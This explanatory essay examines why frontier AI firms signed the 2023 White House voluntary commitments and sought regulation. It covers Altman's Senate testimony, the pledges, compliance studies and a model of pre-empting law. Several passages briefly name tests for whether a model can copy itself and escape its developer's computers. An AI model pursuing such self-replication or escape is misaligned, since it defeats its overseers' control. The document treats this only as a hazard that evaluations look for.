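# Why frontier AI companies welcomed voluntary commitments and called for regulation in 2023

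## What the companies said and signed in 2023

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems. In 2023 the best known were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, a start-up that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring legislators in Washington and Brussels were discussing how to regulate such systems. Several of the companies' leaders asked for regulation. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to the White House commitments, eight voluntary pledges that President Joe Biden's administration had brokered. Nine more companies joined later.

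Their reasons are in dispute. One explanation is that companies regulate themselves to delay, weaken or prevent stricter laws. Another is that they wanted clear rules, influence over which models a law would cover, costs that would fall hardest on smaller rivals, or public trust. Some people take the companies' talk of danger more or less at face value, and think they feared the technology or wanted to stop a race in which each laboratory is less cautious because it expects the others to be.

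### The sequence of events

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped by to tell them that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. According to the White House (2023) readout, the talks covered openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate and verify them, and their security against attackers. Both sides agreed that safeguards needed more work. The only commitment the readout records from the executives is that they would keep talking to the administration.

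Twelve days later, on 16 May, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. In the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he calls government intervention "critical" and suggests licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. Licensing means that a company needs a regulator's permission to build or release certain models, and that the regulator can withdraw it. This goes well beyond registration, which only requires a company to tell the regulator what it is doing. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified beside Altman and also favoured regulation, but she asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told the industry that it did not have to wait for Congress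 and that he hoped for voluntary action.

The seven companies made their voluntary commitments on 21 July, when Biden received them at the White House. Broadband Breakfast's *Seven Tech Companies at White House Commit to Prevent AI Risks* (2023) lists Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the guests. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete". Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the seven included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems.

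On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. Five days earlier, each had pledged to establish or join a forum of this kind. The joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published earlier that month, had proposed a definition based on danger, under which a frontier model is a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Put simply, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best that exist,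 though the companies and their critics argued about the exact boundary.

Eight more companies signed in a second round on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was coming. Biden issued the order in October. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

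| Date | Companies that joined |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple |

Every company in the July group either trained large general-purpose models or, like Amazon, was working to do so alongside a cloud business. The September group included a chip designer (Nvidia), a supplier of training data (Scale AI) and several sellers of business software, to whom some of the pledges barely applied.

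### The eight commitments

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is only a few pages long and groups the pledges under three headings. It names no companies. A separate White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the signatories.

Under safety, companies commit to red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester with a background in biology might, for example, try to coax a chatbot past its refusals and into explaining how to grow a pathogen. The testing is to be both internal and external, the latter with independent experts in the relevant fields, and it is to cover every major public release of a new model within the scope of the commitments. The text lists what testers must look for:

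- help with designing, acquiring or using biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
- the ability to find and exploit flaws in software;
- what a model can do once it has tools, up to the control of physical systems;
- the ability of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

In the other safety pledge, the companies agreed to share standards, good practices and information about emerging dangers with one another and with governments, through a forum or similar mechanism.

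In the security commitments, companies promise to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model, so signatories agree to treat them as core intellectual property, restrict access to staff whose job requires it, store them in a secure environment and run a programme for detecting insider threats. They also agree to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and responsibly report weaknesses in their systems, or to add their AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

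The remaining four commitments fall under the heading of trust. In the first, the companies agreed to mark AI-generated sound and images with a watermark or a record of provenance, and to provide tools for checking whether a given piece came from their system. This does not cover text or the default voices of AI assistants. The second is to publish a report for each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial test results. The third is to prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy. The fourth is to develop frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and to support the education of students and workers.

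These pledges vary widely in how specific they are. The list of hazards for red-teaming, the bounty programme and the restriction of access to weights are specific, and an outsider with enough information could check whether a company has them. The pledge on societal research is much vaguer. In its main sentence, companies "commit generally" to empowering safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, which almost any large technology company could claim to be doing already. The pledge on society's great challenges places no restriction on the companies, since it is a promise to build and apply the systems they were already in business to build.

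The specific pledges on red-teaming and reporting commit a company to test its models and publish reports, but no clause requires it to hold back a model that does badly in testing. Each company decides for itself how much testing is enough and who makes that judgment.

The July pledges were also limited in scope and duration. Those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intend all eight pledges to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version, has the same eight pledges with looser wording. Testers are to attend to the listed hazards "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", red-teaming and information-sharing must be consistent with contractual obligations and privacy law, and a new sentence in the preamble recognises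 that different companies have different responsibilities. The September version also defines scope relative to each company's own best model instead of the industry's. Some of these changes seem sensible for firms that do not train frontier models, but they also gave every later signatory more room to say that a given pledge did not apply to it.

### Legal status

The commitments are neither a statute nor an agency rule. The text sets no penalty for breaking a pledge, assigns no one to monitor compliance, and sets no deadline for companies to report their progress. The companies did pledge to publish reports, but these are about their models, so a company could publish excellent reports while ignoring the other seven pledges. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press observed in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023) that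 some pledges called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

There is a limited legal basis for enforcing the commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue unfair and deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and that it had previously treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as such a practice. A company that announced a bounty programme and never set one up might therefore face a case. The vaguer pledges are hard to enforce this way, because a promise has to be definite before anyone can show that it was false.

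It is hard to establish what the companies did afterwards. A year later, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged adherence "patchy". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to measure it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The commitments contain no criteria for judging compliance, so they first broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. They then searched the public documents of all sixteen signatories up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for the security of model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

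Those figures measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Public information also does not show whether a company changed anything because of its pledge or would have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters more for the question of motive. They suggest that future commitments require a progress report after, say, six months. The 2023 text has no such clause. Nobody withdrew the commitments when President Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order in 2025.

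### How to tell a motive

When a company asks for regulation, people often suspect regulatory capture, which means bending regulation towards the interests of the firms it is meant to govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses a broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, for whom capture is the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. Under that definition, almost all successful lobbying counts. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses a narrower one from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who reserve the word for cases in which a regulator advances the industry's interests instead of the public's. The difference matters here because a company might ask for a rule that helps both itself and the public, which would count as capture only under the broad definition.

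*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states explicitly that regulatory capture can occur without bribery or bad faith. Officials who depend on an industry for information may come to see its problems as the industry does. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

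Suspicion about the companies' motives is not evidence, however, and the motives are hard to separate because a company can have several at once. The July text gives three reasons for red-teaming in a single sentence: it makes for successful products, secures public confidence, and guards against threats to national security. A signatory could hold all three sincerely. Motives can also differ within a company. A chief executive who worries about the technology may employ a policy team that thinks mostly about next year's legislation. For example, Anderljung and colleagues, including contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, judge that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, but they note that no contributor's name implies an employer's endorsement.

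What companies say about their own motives is weak evidence of what those motives are. A statement helps identify a motive only if a company without that motive would have been less likely to make it, and a frightened executive and a calculating one have every reason to say the same things to a Senate subcommittee. Signing a pledge is not much better evidence when the pledge describes what the company already does. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that many AI companies were already red-teaming their systems. Altman had told the Senate in May that OpenAI spent over six months on evaluations, external red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities before it released GPT-4, so a promise to red-team the next model required little change, at least for OpenAI.

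Better evidence comes from the texts companies signed, their private lobbying, and their response to binding bills. A signed text shows what a company was willing to promise and, by its omissions, what it was not, although a negotiated text also reflects the government's wishes. Private lobbying shows what a company asks of officials when the public is not listening, and any difference between those requests and its public statements reveals something that neither shows alone. A company that wanted regulation should support, or at least not fight, a binding bill that resembles its own proposals, though it may sincerely want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad.

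Actions that cost money are the hardest to fake. If a company delays a profitable release or turns away revenue on safety grounds, it does something that a firm without real concern would not have found worthwhile. Economists call this a costly signal. The net cost is hard to measure, however, because caution can also win customers, recruits and the goodwill of regulators. If those gains exceed the lost revenue, a firm without real concern would have reason to do the same.

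## Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first in a series of hearings on AI oversight. Three witnesses testified under oath: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a critic of current systems. Altman asked for much more than the companies would agree to in July, and he had to explain under questioning how his proposals would work.

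### What Altman asked for

Altman asked for stricter regulation at the hearing than in his written statement. In the statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for building and releasing models above a threshold of capability, together with incentives for companies to comply. Registration, the weaker of the two requirements, would have satisfied this recommendation. At the hearing, he spoke of licensing and testing but did not mention registration. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like his should need a licence, Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away, even if that put a company out of business.

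His fullest answer came when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would introduce if they were "queen or king for a day". In the official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Altman's answer has three points:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could revoke the licence and would enforce safety standards.
2. The standards would centre on tests for dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
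3. Independent experts, in addition to the company and the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

The three points depend on one another. An agency needs a standard for granting or withdrawing licences, the tests provide that standard, and the auditors check that the company has reported its results honestly. Altman said less about who would write the tests. In his written statement, he suggested that the government bring together a broad range of experts and organisations, presumably including the companies, to set the standards and keep them up to date. He offered to send Kennedy a longer list of tests and the names of people qualified to run the agency. Such offers are common in Washington and are one of the ordinary ways an industry comes to shape its regulator.

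Kennedy later asked in writing for the specific list of tests that a model has to pass before OpenAI releases it. Altman's written replies of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (Altman 2023), contained no such list. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times it used "more holistic and qualitative criteria", including whether its understanding of the risks had become reasonably stable. A safety board gave closer review to models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Altman had therefore asked Congress to require pass-or-fail tests while his own company still released models partly on judgement, so Congress could not have written the rule he wanted by copying OpenAI's practice. This does not prove that he was insincere, since he also wrote that several laboratories were still researching standardised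 tests for dangerous capabilities.

Altman also told Senator Dick Durbin that the United States should act first but that global rules would be needed. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear programmes, as a precedent. He thought the idea was more practical than it sounded, because few companies could make the necessary chips and the United States had power over them.

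### Which models would need a licence

Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated and asked Altman to suggest a definition. Altman said the easiest way would be a compute threshold, which would require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. He preferred capability thresholds, which would require a licence for any model that could do certain things. He thought these would be harder to write but more accurate.

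A company can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure, but computation is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Altman said the computation threshold would have to change, and would go down as researchers found more efficient methods. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. This is a problem for a licence to *build* a model, which his written statement proposed alongside a licence to release one, because the developer would need permission before tests could show whether the model required it.

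When Ossoff asked which capabilities should count, Altman offered to follow up later, but then gave two examples off the cuff: the ability to help create novel biological agents, and the ability to persuade or manipulate people, or to influence their behaviour or beliefs. The second example fits poorly with the rest of his testimony. Earlier that morning he had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. If persuasion was the threshold, OpenAI's existing models were arguably near or over it.

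But Altman did not want licences for existing models. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that covered so much, and she observed that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed that current models did not call for a licensing agency. He wanted it for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and he said this might take a long time. His June answers likewise supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable models, and left open how to define them. (By May 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported, he was telling senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous".)

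### What the proposals would have cost OpenAI

The licensing proposal of May 2023 would have placed almost no immediate burden on OpenAI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already on the market and would have stayed there without a licence. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, and Congress would have needed at least that long to create a licensing agency.

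Licensing could later have harmed OpenAI severely, because an agency that can refuse or withdraw a licence, rather than the company, decides whether a product is released. For a company that sells access to its newest model, a refusal could be worse than almost any fine. If Altman wanted only rules that wouldn't burden OpenAI, his ready agreement to this one needs explaining. One possible explanation is that he didn't expect Congress to pass it. Several senators spent the morning regretting that Congress had never managed to regulate social media, but the hearing doesn't show what Altman expected.

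Testing and audits were closer to what OpenAI already did. According to Altman's written statement, the company had spent months evaluating and red-teaming GPT-4 before its release, and had arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to examine whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. A law requiring such work would have added little to OpenAI's costs while raising those of any competitor that did less. Giving someone outside the company the power to fail a model would have been new.

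The proposals also suited the way OpenAI sold its models. It shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, and outside developers used the models through an interface that OpenAI could monitor. In June Altman wrote that licence holders could be required to adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards", many of which OpenAI already had. A developer that publishes its models' weights cannot monitor their use or recall them, so the same requirement might have prevented it from releasing models that way.

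When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China or someone else moved ahead, or impose requirements on small companies that only large ones could meet. He said that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leading companies, and that startups, open-source projects and independent researchers should have room to work (rush transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He added that these smaller groups would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm. GeekWire (2023) called his encouragement of oversight a marked contrast with technology leaders of the past.

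If Congress had followed that description, the heaviest duties would have fallen on OpenAI and a handful of rivals of similar size. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that he wanted rules to crush startups. Exempting startups would also have been good for OpenAI's business, because many of them were customers that built products on its models. But the exemption might have shrunk over time. If regulators lowered a compute threshold as training methods improved, as Altman expected, smaller developers would have needed a licence just as they became able to afford to build powerful models.

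Altman was more guarded about rules that would have affected OpenAI immediately. Hawley proposed that Congress simply let people harmed by generative AI sue the companies. Altman asked whether they couldn't do so already, and agreed that clearer laws would be good. In his June answers, he wrote that liability should be shared among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models and the users. He warned that overly strict liability could lead companies to heavily restrict what their systems offer, but also that lax rules would let a company profit at society's expense. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit to not training on songwriters' copyrighted work without consent. He said that creators should have control over their work and benefit from the technology, but did not make the commitment.

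Altman was most willing to accept licensing, the rule whose burdens were furthest in the future. A self-interested company would behave this way, but so would someone who believed that the worst dangers would come from future systems. Such a person would prefer licensing, which is meant to prevent a catastrophe, to lawsuits, which are a poor remedy after one.

Altman's answer about a pause fits the self-interested account less well. That spring an open letter had called for a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By his own account a six-month pause would have done OpenAI little harm, and it would have kept every competitor behind the company that had released GPT-4. But Altman told Hawley that the letter's frame was wrong and that audits, red-teaming and safety standards mattered more than a set length of time. If his main aim had been to hold back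 competitors, he could easily have endorsed the pause on safety grounds.

Altman's testimony also anticipated the voluntary pledges of July. In his written statement, he mentioned the White House meeting earlier in May and said he looked forward to announcing "meaningful steps" with the administration. In June he wrote that companies could make voluntary commitments on pre-release testing, content provenance, and trust and safety even before new laws were fully in place. The July pledges cover the same areas. Two others, on bug bounties and protecting model weights, match practices he had told the Senate OpenAI already followed.

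### IBM's alternative and Marcus's warning

On IBM's behalf, Montgomery proposed "precision regulation," with the strictest rules for the uses of AI that put people at most risk. The law would define those uses clearly. For instance, a bank could use a language model to draft advertisements with few formalities, but would face strict rules if it used the same model to decide who gets a loan. Companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk systems and show how they performed in tests for bias, and consumers would know when they were dealing with an AI system.

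| | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the strictest rules | Capability or training compute above a threshold | A high-risk use | Release to a very large public |
| New agency | Yes | Preferred to build on existing regulators | Yes, at cabinet level |
| Licence | Yes, for future systems | "Potentially", for some systems | Yes |
| Main check | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits | Impact assessments | Safety review before release, as for new drugs |

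Hirono's main objection to IBM's plan was that it is hard to regulate a general-purpose system by use when its maker cannot know what people will do with it. The same tool, she said, can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery's best argument was that existing agencies could already act in their own fields, and she did not want to delay rules for present harms while Congress designed a new body. When Senator Chris Coons replied that those agencies lacked money and legal powers, she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker pressed her later, she also accepted that a specialised agency might be needed one day.

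IBM's plan might have burdened OpenAI more than Altman's in the short run. Rules on high-risk uses could have applied to ChatGPT as soon as people relied on it in medicine or hiring, whereas Altman's licence would have applied only to a later generation of models. IBM sold mainly to businesses, had no consumer platform, and already had an AI ethics board and tools for detecting bias, so its proposal suited its circumstances about as well as Altman's suited OpenAI's, though Montgomery said that IBM had called for this kind of regulation for years before the hearing.

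Marcus supported much stricter control than IBM did. He wanted companies to make a safety case, an argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms, and to have outside scientists review it before they released the system to something like 100 million people. In his opening statement, he said that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and that OpenAI, founded to work free of financial pressure, was now largely beholden to Microsoft.

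Marcus warned about regulatory capture in reply to Welch, straight after Altman's answer on the dangers of an agency. He said that regulation might only appear to do something, like greenwashing, and that "we just keep out the little players" because only big companies could bear the burden. People who suspect Altman's motives can find support in that remark, but Marcus didn't aim it at Altman. He introduced it as another danger for the list and said he fully agreed with what Altman had just said. Altman had already raised the possibility of a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't".

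Altman had therefore both proposed licensing and described how it could protect large companies. Someone scheming to get that protection might have kept quiet about it, although admitting an objection early is also a good way to weaken it. Marcus showed that the danger does not depend on anyone's intentions, because if Congress designed the licence badly, it would shut out small companies whether the companies that asked for it were sincere or cynical.

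Booker raised the same worry about concentration. Altman told him that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train the most advanced models. He said this was dangerous but also had a benefit, because the authorities would have fewer companies to watch. He may well have been right, but the view also suited his interests as the head of one of those companies.

### Altman's pay and equity

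After hearing the three-point plan, Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

The exchange made a strong impression because it removed the most obvious motive for seeking regulation. A law that protects a company from competition enriches a founder with a large stake in it, but a favourable licensing law would not have enriched Altman in this way if he owned none of OpenAI. He had also written that a non-profit controlled the business, a cap limited what investors and employees could earn, and the independent directors held no equity.

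Altman's answer, however, covered only equity in OpenAI. It did not address stakes held indirectly, such as through an investment fund, or his investments in other companies that might do business with OpenAI, and Kennedy did not ask about either. Even without shares, Altman had reason to want OpenAI to win, because his standing depended on its success. The company also depended on investors who did expect a return, above all Microsoft, which had announced a further multibillion-dollar investment that January. Altman's lack of equity is therefore some evidence about his personal motives but very little about OpenAI's.

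### How the senators received him

The senators were mostly delighted to hear companies ask for regulation. Senator Dick Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall when large companies had last come before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, said that many industries claim to favour rules but object to every actual rule, and that he sensed something "genuine and authentic" in these witnesses. Senator Cory Booker told Altman that he believed in his values. Even Gary Marcus, a fellow witness sitting next to Altman, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent in person in a way that did not come across on television.

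Some of this goodwill predated the hearing. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do", and Booker mentioned earlier conversations of his own. The goodwill also depended on what a witness was willing to accept. Graham wanted a new agency. He told Altman, who supported one, that he was on the right track, but he was sharp with Montgomery when she hesitated and said no, even though her proposals were serious and quite detailed. Such goodwill is useful to a company likely to face years of legislation, whether or not anyone intended it.

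Senators who praised Altman's openness still had doubts about the agency he proposed. Hawley preferred lawsuits because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around" them if they lacked money and scientific expertise. He also said that rules can help the biggest companies grow and keep competitors out.

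*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) argues that the industry's influence went beyond cordial relations with senators. Leach sorted statements from about fifteen hours of testimony, given at six hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, into themes. She found that industry witnesses often said, and senators agreed, that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. In her view, these beliefs made limited regulation look sensible and left little room to consider slowing the technology or reducing the companies' power. Leach also notes that senators tended to drop the industry's qualifications. For example, Altman had said that current systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive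 uses".

The study shows that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but it offers weaker evidence of who influenced whom. Blumenthal spoke of the promise of curing cancer in his opening remarks on 16 May, before any witness had spoken. Leach compares Booker's remark that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle with the same metaphor from a scientist at the chip designer Nvidia, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third. The senators may have picked up such ideas in private meetings with the companies, but they may equally have taken them from the press or from each other.

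Her reading of Altman's words about small companies is also open to question. She quotes his wish that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers, and presents it as part of a case for "unfettered AI development". She points out that the largest technology companies buy startups or hire away their founders and staff rather than protect them, which is a fair reason for scepticism when a Microsoft-backed company speaks up for small business. But Altman was explaining to Ossoff where to set the threshold for requiring a licence, and he went on to say that systems above it should be licensed "in a very intense way".

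## Forestalling stricter law

In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal told AI companies that they did not have to wait for Congress, inviting them to regulate themselves until a law arrived. But self-regulation can also forestall a law. If an industry restrains itself a little, people may conclude that a statute is unnecessary or not urgent, and the industry avoids a much stricter one. Forestalling can also succeed when a law passes, if it passes later or in a weaker form. Economists usually call this preemption, but in American politics that word can also mean a national law or order overriding state laws, which OpenAI asked for in 2025.

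### How a pledge can stop a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how an industry can forestall stricter law, using industrial pollution as its case. To win a law, ordinary people have to learn about an issue, organise and lobby, and they will do this only if the law is worth the effort. An industry can therefore discourage them by giving them part of what they want in advance. This is similar to a company keeping out a new competitor by making its market less profitable to enter, except that the industry keeps its opponents out of politics by making them better off.

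A simplified version of the model has three steps:

1. The firm chooses a voluntary standard, v, which may be zero.
2. Citizens see the pledge and decide whether to fight for a law. Fighting costs them a fixed amount, F.
3. If they fight, the law passes with probability p and imposes a stricter standard, m. If they lose, or never fight, the firm keeps to its pledge.

Let B be the benefit that the public gets from a given standard, and C the cost of that standard to the firm. Citizens who stay at home get B(v). Citizens who fight pay F and get B(m) if they win, but they still have B(v) if they lose. The only thing they can gain by fighting is therefore the difference between the law and the pledge, and they gain it only with probability p. They stay at home when

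p × (B(m) − B(v)) ≤ F

If the firm makes no pledge and citizens fight, it can expect to pay p × C(m). If it makes a pledge just large enough to keep them at home, it pays C(v) for certain. The pledge is the cheaper choice when

C(v) < p × C(m)

An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose that each unit of strictness is worth 10 to the public, and that the firm's cost is the square of the level of strictness, so each added unit costs more than the last. The law would set a standard of 10, which would benefit the public by 100 and cost the firm 100. A campaign for the law costs citizens 20.

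If the law has a 50% chance of passing, citizens who have no pledge will campaign for it, because a 50% chance of gaining 100 is worth 50 and the campaign costs them 20. If the firm pledges 6, they already have a benefit of 60, and the law would add only 40. A 50% chance of gaining 40 is worth 20, which equals the cost of the campaign, and the model assumes that citizens do nothing when they are indifferent. The firm pays 36 instead of an expected 50. If the law has only a 25% chance of passing, a pledge of 2 is enough, since the law would add 80 and a quarter of 80 is again 20. The firm then pays 4 instead of an expected 25.

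| Chance that the law would pass | Smallest pledge that prevents a campaign | Cost of that pledge to the firm | Firm's expected cost without a pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 64 | 100 |
| 50% | 6 | 36 | 50 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 20% | None needed | 0 | 0 |

Companies pledge less when the threat of legislation is weaker, and nothing when it is weak enough. Weak pledges therefore do not by themselves show that an industry has outwitted anyone, since stricter law may have had little chance of passing anyway.

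Forestalling works best against people who find it hard to organise. If a campaign costs citizens 10 instead of 20 and the law has an even chance of passing, the firm must pledge 8 to stop them from campaigning. That pledge costs it 64, more than the 50 it expects to pay if they campaign, so it makes no pledge.

Lobbying over the contents of a bill also lets a firm forestall it with a smaller pledge. If the firm persuades legislators to lower the proposed standard from 10 to 5, again with an even chance and a campaign cost of 20, the pledge it needs falls from 6 to 1. A company might therefore do both, regulating itself a little in public while privately asking officials for a milder bill.

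In the example, citizens also do better with the pledge than they would in a fight without one. The pledge gives them 60 for certain, whereas a campaign would give them an expected 50 and cost them 20, for a net of 30. The case against forestalling is that they would have had 100 if the law already existed, but they would have had to campaign for that law, and it might not have passed.

This conclusion depends on the firm keeping its word. A firm that pledges 6 and delivers 3 pays only 9, and citizens who believe the pledge still won't push for a stricter law. If they suspect the truth, they discount the pledge and may push for one. Nobody monitored the White House commitments, and public evidence of compliance was patchy, so the gap between pledge and performance matters more here than in the simple model.

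Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. This supports the theory's claim that firms restrain themselves when a law seems more likely, but it doesn't test the claim that their restraint then stops the law.

A firm that cannot stop a law for good can still benefit from delaying it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest over time between a firm, activists who can boycott it and a regulator. When a regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to preempt public rules, and the activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Two years without a law could have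 been worth a lot to an AI company in 2023, which was still building its market and released a much more capable model every year or so.

### Whether voluntary rules weaken support for laws

In the model, people demand less law when an industry restrains itself. This assumption is hard to check by observation because industries tend to regulate themselves when demand for a law is high, so a simple comparison might suggest that pledges increase that demand. An experiment avoids the problem because the researchers decide what each participant learns about an industry's behaviour.

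In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) respond to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation society Audubon helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry took part.

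The result is more surprising for officials and activists than for voters. Voters may know little about a policy and take a company's announcement at face value, but officials and activists deal with such announcements regularly and might be expected to see through a modest one. Malhotra, writing on his business school's website (Stanford GSB, 2019), described the strategy as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that firms are trying to solve the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary.

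The finding about full participation fits the White House commitments quite well, since most of the companies able to build frontier models signed them at the start. If only one company had signed, legislators would have had an obvious reason to regulate the others, which would have benefited from the absence of a law without making any commitment. By bringing the companies together, the White House did the coordinating that an industry intent on forestalling stricter law would otherwise have had to do itself. However, the administration had its own reasons to want everyone in, and any set of safety rules works better if no major developer is exempt.

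The result may not carry over to AI. Environmental regulation is an old subject, and most people already have a view on it. In 2023 many people were hearing about the dangers of AI for the first time, and a pledge may have made them think there was a problem for the law to solve. The July text committed companies to test whether their models could copy themselves or help someone build a biological weapon, which was unlikely to reassure people that no law was needed.

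### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act

Europe offers a more direct test of the motive because the companies faced an actual bill there. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest ordinary requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as "high risk". That label works well for a program with a single use, such as sorting job applications. Legislators had more difficulty with general-purpose systems, which can sort applications but also do thousands of harmless tasks.

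*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. It was published on 20 June 2023, five weeks after Altman's Senate testimony. He had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation.

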